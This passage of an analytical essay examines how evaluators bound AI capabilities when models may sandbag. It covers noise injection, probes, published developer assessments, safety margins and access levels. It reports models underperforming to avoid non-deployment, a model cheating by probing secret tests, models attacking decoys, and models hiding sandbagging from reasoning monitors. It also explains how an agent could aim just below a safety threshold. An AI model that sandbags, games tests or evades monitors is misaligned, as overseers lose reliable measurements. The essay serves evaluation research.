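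Uncertainty about detection rates makes a capability bound uncertain too. In the earlier example, *q* is 0.5 and a model has a 12% chance of having the dangerous capability after one failed test. If a probe catches 88% of sandbagging with 2% false alarms, a clean result lowers *q* to about 0.11 and the chance of the capability to just under 5%. If the probe catches only 31%, which is what a balanced accuracy of 0.65 implies with 1% false alarms, a clean result lowers that chance only to about 10.5%. Running the probe on more transcripts may not help much, because a probe that can't detect one model's way of sandbagging will probably keep missing it.

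### Adding noise to the weights

An evaluator can use noise injection without knowing what deception looks like inside a model. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, add small random numbers to a model's weights and test it again. Training has tuned an honest model's weights to give good answers, so a random change should almost always make its answers worse. A sandbagging model has both a skill and a mechanism for holding it back. If the noise breaks the mechanism first, the score rises before it falls.

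For each model, they tried 100 noise levels with five sets of random numbers. They then divided the best score by the score without noise. An honest model's ratio should be close to 1.

| Model and test | Trying | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3-8B, school science | 1.03 | 1.97 |
| Llama-3-8B, dangerous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Phi-3-small, dangerous knowledge | 1.03 | 1.20 |
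| Password-locked DeepSeek 7B, maths | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, maths | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The sandbagging version improved more in every case, and a simple classifier using only this ratio was right 96.2% of the time on models it hadn't seen. But the ratios exaggerate some differences, because a model whose score rises from 2% to 20% gets a ratio of 10 and is still doing badly. The gap between honest and sandbagging models can also be small. Llama-3-8B had a ratio of 1.14 on maths when honest and 1.18 on dangerous knowledge when sandbagging.

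Mistral Large is the most interesting case because nobody told it to underperform. It was told to do its best, but it also read a developer's note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well at maths. It got 66.6% of 30 problems right, and two noisy versions got all 30. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because a model with a two-thirds chance of solving each problem would get a perfect score about once in 190,000 attempts, and the search made about 500.

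The note's incentive didn't appear in the reasoning of the two perfect versions. Noise may have disrupted a plan to underperform, or it may only have reduced the model's attention to the note. In the second case, the method might not work on an agent whose motive comes from its training. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that they have only one case of sandbagging without an instruction to do so, and that harder tasks may depend on more fragile skills, which noise could destroy before it stops the sandbagging.

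Noise later worked less well in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* and in the tests by Niyigaba and colleagues.

A higher score under noise is still useful because it raises the lower bound. But if noise doesn't raise the score, the model may be unable to do the task, or its sandbagging may be at least as robust to noise as its skill.

### Srivastava's white-box theorem

Srivastava's black-box theorems concern models that misbehave only on rare trigger inputs. Srivastava also has a theorem about an evaluator who can examine the model's internals with a probe for detecting triggers. The probe's quality, γ, is the share of triggers it catches plus the share of other inputs it clears, minus 1. A perfect probe has γ = 1, and a coin toss has γ = 0.

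Suppose the probe catches 90% of triggers and clears 95% of other inputs, so γ = 0.85. If 10% of deployment inputs are triggers, the probe flags 13.5% of all inputs (9% triggers and 4.5% false alarms). An evaluator who knows the error rates can calculate the true share of triggers as (0.135 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.1. The evaluator also measures the average harm on flagged and unflagged inputs, corrects for the probe's mistakes, and combines the results into an estimate of deployment risk.

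According to the theorem, the estimate will be within ε of the truth, except with probability η, if the evaluator draws at least

18/(γ²ε²) · log(12/η)

inputs from deployment and as many from testing. Here ε is the error the evaluator will accept, not the frequency of triggers. With γ = 0.85 and both ε and η at 0.05, that is about 55,000 of each. With γ = 0.5, it is about 158,000.

The formula doesn't depend on how rare triggers are in testing, but access to the model's internals doesn't explain this advantage over black-box evaluation. Srivastava also lets the evaluator with internal access sample deployment inputs, which the black-box evaluator cannot do. With the same inputs and a way to measure the harm on each, a black-box evaluator could take the average. By Hoeffding's inequality, which the theorem itself uses, about 740 inputs would give the same accuracy.

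A probe could still help if harm is hard to measure in deployment. The evaluator would only have to count triggers in deployment, and could measure in testing how much harm they cause. This works only if some triggers appear in testing, and none do if the agent holds back on every test input.

The proof also mistakenly leaves out the trigger rate in the last step of justifying the correction for average harm, and the correction is biased. If every trigger in the example causes the maximum harm and other inputs cause none, the true risk is 0.1. Srivastava's formulas give about 0.015, no matter how many inputs the evaluator draws.

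Even a repaired theorem would assume that the evaluator knows how accurate the probe is. If the probe in the example actually caught only 20% of this model's triggers, it would flag 6.5% of inputs, and the evaluator would estimate that 1.8% were triggers, when the true figure is 10%. More samples would narrow the margin of error around 1.8% but would not correct the estimate.

To measure how often a probe catches withholding, researchers need cases where they know a model is withholding. *Did you lie?* points out that this is circular for lies, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says already requires some way of detecting the lie. The tests therefore leave out lies that nobody can detect. A capable model might also notice that researchers are testing a detector and lie in an obvious way, saving its subtler methods for deployment. The developer would then overestimate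 how often the probe catches withholding, and trust it too much when it finds none.

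## How developers and regulators state that a capability is absent

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before anyone can prove what it cannot do. Their published assessments therefore make claims about missing capabilities, but the wording varies. In 2026, Anthropic concluded that several of its models had not crossed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI said it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra. METR, the evaluation group formerly called ARC Evals, judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible, even though its own measurement of the model was unreliable. Only OpenAI's claim would still hold if the model had been underperforming on purpose.

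### "The threshold is not crossed"

Anthropic distinguishes two levels of chemical and biological capability. CB-1 covers weapons that already exist, and CB-2 covers new ones. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records a change in how Anthropic defines CB-2, a dangerous-capability threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy used to describe CB-2 in terms of help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. In version 3.3, a model reaches CB-2 only if it could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, not a substantive change. But it is easier to show that a model can't replace a leading specialist than to show that it gives a team little help.

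In the June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, but thought that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

Anthropic, which has full access to its own models, combined automated and human testing for a later model, Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR, in an independent review of the public evidence, notes that the conclusion depends heavily on the human testing. Skilled testers can often get more out of a model than a fixed list of prompts can, so their failure is fair evidence about what attackers could get from it. But if the model gave the testers slightly worse advice than it could have, they would make less progress, and Anthropic would record a lower capability. The conclusion therefore assumes that the model was trying to help.

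Anthropic supports some claims that a capability is absent by comparing models. It determined that Claude Sonnet 5 does not cross the company's threshold for automated AI research because Sonnet 5 is less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. If Mythos 5 is below the threshold and Sonnet 5 is less capable, then Sonnet 5 is below it too. The evaluations show only that Sonnet 5 scored lower, but a developer also knows each model's size and amount of training, which a model can't fake. The comparison is therefore more trustworthy than a low score alone, though any error about Mythos 5 carries over to Sonnet 5.

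One of Anthropic's grounds for its conclusion about Opus 5 was that the model is not close to substituting for the company's researchers and engineers. METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic assessment of automated research, from February 2026, and found that it relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. Evidence from everyday work is harder for a model to manipulate than a test score, because the model would have to be less useful all the time. Such evidence is also harder for outsiders to check, and METR had to ask Anthropic more than two dozen questions.

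### "We cannot rule it out"

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said OpenAI could not rule out this level for Astra. The paper cited several days of internal evaluations and the views of experts, but gave no details of how OpenAI had elicited the model's abilities. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

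This claim holds whether or not Astra was trying. If it was holding back, its real ability was even higher, and the precautions were even more necessary. The weakness is that OpenAI made the announcement because Astra's scores were high. If a strategic agent scored low, the capability would be just as hard to rule out, but nobody would have had a reason to say so.

Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model did meet the Critical threshold. The strongest evidence came from long, unaided attacks on real software. According to the system card, OpenAI gave Astra web access, its highest reasoning setting and up to 64 helper agents, while experts supervised without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had broken into a browser. The experts found that this copy lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that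 release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside security company, got a different result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, but it didn't successfully attack any fully hardened target or solve any of the seven hardest challenges. The two results don't conflict, because Irregular used different targets and worked in sandboxes without public internet access. But someone who had seen only Irregular's failures might have concluded that Astra was below the Critical level.

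OpenAI's system card for Astra describes the company's evaluations as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, which more prompting, fine-tuning or better scaffolding might exceed. OpenAI still concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical in biology, because the model did not reach the threshold on any of the four relevant tests.

| Test | Astra's best result | Line for Critical |
|---|---|---|
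| Predicting which altered virus shells will package properly | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Predicting how mutations change a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predicting how a virus and its bacterial host will evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

OpenAI also tested a helpful-only version, so refusals probably don't explain these scores. It set three of the four lines partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and acknowledges that this was difficult. For the human protein, it gave Astra laboratory results for about half of the mutations and asked it to predict the rest. Designing something new would be harder, so OpenAI reasons that a poor result may indicate limited ability at the Critical level, which is a reasonable inference if the model was trying to do well.

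For its lower level, High, OpenAI uses probes to find refusals and counts each one as a success. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, this correction raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, past the 80% line. OpenAI calls the corrected score a conservative upper bound on performance. The bound accounts for refusals, which evaluators can recognise, but not for sandbagging, because a deliberately wrong answer looks like any other wrong answer. To correct for sandbagging in the same way, OpenAI would have to count every wrong answer as a success, which would give every model a score of 100%.

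Astra's biology results were also uneven. OpenAI gives figures for Astra and its predecessor, Sol, on five tests of Critical ability, two of which it is retiring. Astra did clearly better than Sol on one, about the same on two and worse on two. On one of the tests being retired, which involves picking out proteins that bind to a target, Astra scored 0% and Sol scored 7.6%. Astra was far ahead of Sol in hacking, however.

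An evaluator worried about sandbagging should want an explanation for this pattern. Sandbagging isn't the only possible one, since training may have improved Astra's programming more than its biology, and the protein test had known faults. SecureBio's results were also mixed. Astra did better than Sol at reproducing published biological AI models but worse on one knowledge test. These results don't show that Astra was sandbagging, but by its own account OpenAI probably couldn't have reliably detected sandbagging, so the claim about biology depends on Astra not being inclined to do it.

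### A judgement without a stable measurement

METR (2026) tested Sol before its release, using the final model and a version without safeguards. METR could send prompts and read the model's private reasoning. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risk and supplied instructions for setting up its own software tools. METR's list of what it received doesn't include fine-tuning or access to internal activations.

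METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same tools. In one case, it hid code in its early submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts in which Sol cheated.

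| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success is the same worst-case approach OpenAI takes to refusals, but here it gives no useful limit. The cheating does suggest that Sol was trying to score well on those tasks, which makes sandbagging on them less likely.

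METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that Sol was not far beyond existing models. The conclusion therefore depends on OpenAI's scores being genuine and on Sol not being a sudden jump in capability. The trend is a good reason to doubt that there was a jump, but METR could not use it to detect one that the model was hiding.

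Later evidence supports METR's judgement. In September, OpenAI found that Astra, a stronger model than Sol, did not reach even the High level for self-improvement, which is below Critical. This is reassuring about Sol if Astra's scores are genuine.

Sol cheated and concealed misconduct fairly openly, which METR found reassuring. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch and report such behaviour, it would probably also notice something worse. METR warned that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

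OpenAI set up decoy targets during hacking tests to see whether two models, Sol and Astra, would attack them instead of doing their assigned task. Without production safeguards, Sol went for the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI attributes the difference to Astra's better alignment. But Astra is also much better than Sol at evading monitors when told to, so its clean record is weaker evidence of alignment than the same record would have been from Sol.

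METR says a traditional pre-release test can't settle this kind of question, because settling it requires deep access to a developer's internal systems. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* now proposes examining developers' internal incidents and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. METR worked on the Sol report under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but advises the public not to treat the report as formal oversight.

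### Safety margins

A developer using a safety margin takes precautions while a model's measured score is still below the dangerous level. If that level is 50% and the margin is 20 points, the developer acts once the score reaches 30%. Google DeepMind's alert threshold works similarly.

In its 2024 elicitation guidelines, METR wanted evaluators to estimate what a model could do with moderate further improvement, without making all those improvements first. After the final test, the evaluators would declare that they knew of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin was large enough to cover gains from better elicitation, larger scale and more time.

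The guidelines contain no method for calculating the margin, but they suggest ways to check it. A second team could try to raise the score, or evaluators could wait and compare later agents with the projection. METR accepted that a team trying 100 strategies might find one that produced a large gain within a week. Evaluators only had to vouch that no *known* approach would predictably produce such a gain.

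These checks work for shortfalls with ordinary causes, such as poor tools or too little time. For deliberate underperformance, METR's guidelines recommend but don't require a different check. Evaluators run the whole procedure on a password-locked model and see whether the lock changes the final score. If it does, the difference shows how much hidden ability the procedure missed, and evaluators could use it as a margin.

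The margin could be very large. When Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of one password-locked model, its score stayed at least 32 points below what it could do. If the danger line were 50%, a 32-point margin would mean taking precautions at a score of 18%, which many harmless models would probably exceed.

A bigger problem is that a margin measured on password-locked models doesn't cover a strategic agent that adjusts its score to stay below the threshold. A locked model imitates the same weak model wherever the evaluator sets the threshold, so a margin can account for its underperformance. But if the agent learns that precautions now start at 18%, it can aim for 15%.

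The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has a safety and security chapter for developers of the most advanced models. Those who sign it commit to state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of under-elicitation and of deception during evaluations, such as sandbagging. They also commit to a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

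A developer can reduce ordinary under-elicitation by spending more on tools, prompts and fine-tuning, and an outside team can check the result by trying to do better. Checking that a developer has dealt with deception is much harder. A developer might use the best methods available and still fail to detect a model like Astra. Using those methods would then show serious effort, but it wouldn't show that the model's score was an upper bound.

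### One evaluation at four levels of access

Suppose a model becomes dangerous if it can solve 50% of a set of hacking tasks. It solves 12% when prompted. The evaluator then fine-tunes it on demonstrations that would score 60%, and it solves 31%. Checks of its internals find no sign that it is withholding anything. The claims the evaluator can make depend on how many of these tests they were able to run.

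| Access | Result | Strongest claim | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers only | 12% | The model can solve at least 12% | Its successes are genuine |
| Also a version without refusals, and the private reasoning | 12%, with no visible plan to fail | The model is below 50% with tools like these | A sandbagging model would reveal itself in its reasoning |
| Also fine-tuning | 31% | The model could solve at most 31% before training | Training brings out any skill up to the level of the demonstrations |
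| Also internal activations | No sign of withholding | The same 31% limit, with more confidence | The checks can detect this model's way of withholding |

An evaluator who sees only prompts and answers can't conclude that the model's ability is below 50% without assuming that its score understates that ability by fewer than 38 points. The answers provide no evidence for this assumption.

The second level is roughly what METR had with Sol. Testing a version without refusals rules out refusals as the explanation for a low score. How much the evaluator learns from the model's reasoning depends on the model. Sol rarely managed to hide its sandbagging from a monitor that read its reasoning, but Astra usually did. If a model like Astra showed no sign of sandbagging in its reasoning, the evaluator would be little better off than at the first level.

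Fine-tuning gives the first upper bound because the demonstrations scored above the danger threshold and the model failed to match them. If the demonstrations had scored only 30%, a score of 31% after training would not have set an upper bound.

The bound also leaves less margin than it appears to. If there were 100 tasks, the trained model's true success rate could be as high as about 41% because of sampling error alone. That leaves nine points to cover any skill that training failed to bring out. Nine points might be enough if training recovered nearly everything, as it did in several of the experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, but would be far too few to cover the 32-point shortfall that Niyigaba and colleagues found. The evaluator could check which case is closer by locking a copy of the model on a related task that it does well, then training it in the same way.

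The internal checks change the chance that the model can solve more than 50% of the tasks and is still hiding it, but not the 31% figure. Suppose the evaluator puts that chance at 10% after fine-tuning. If the checks catch 88% of withholding models and wrongly flag 2% of honest ones, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1.3%. If they catch only 31% of withholding models and wrongly flag 1% of honest ones, it falls to about 7%. An alarm from the better checks would have raised it to about 83%, and the evaluator could then claim only that the trained model solves at least 31% of the tasks.
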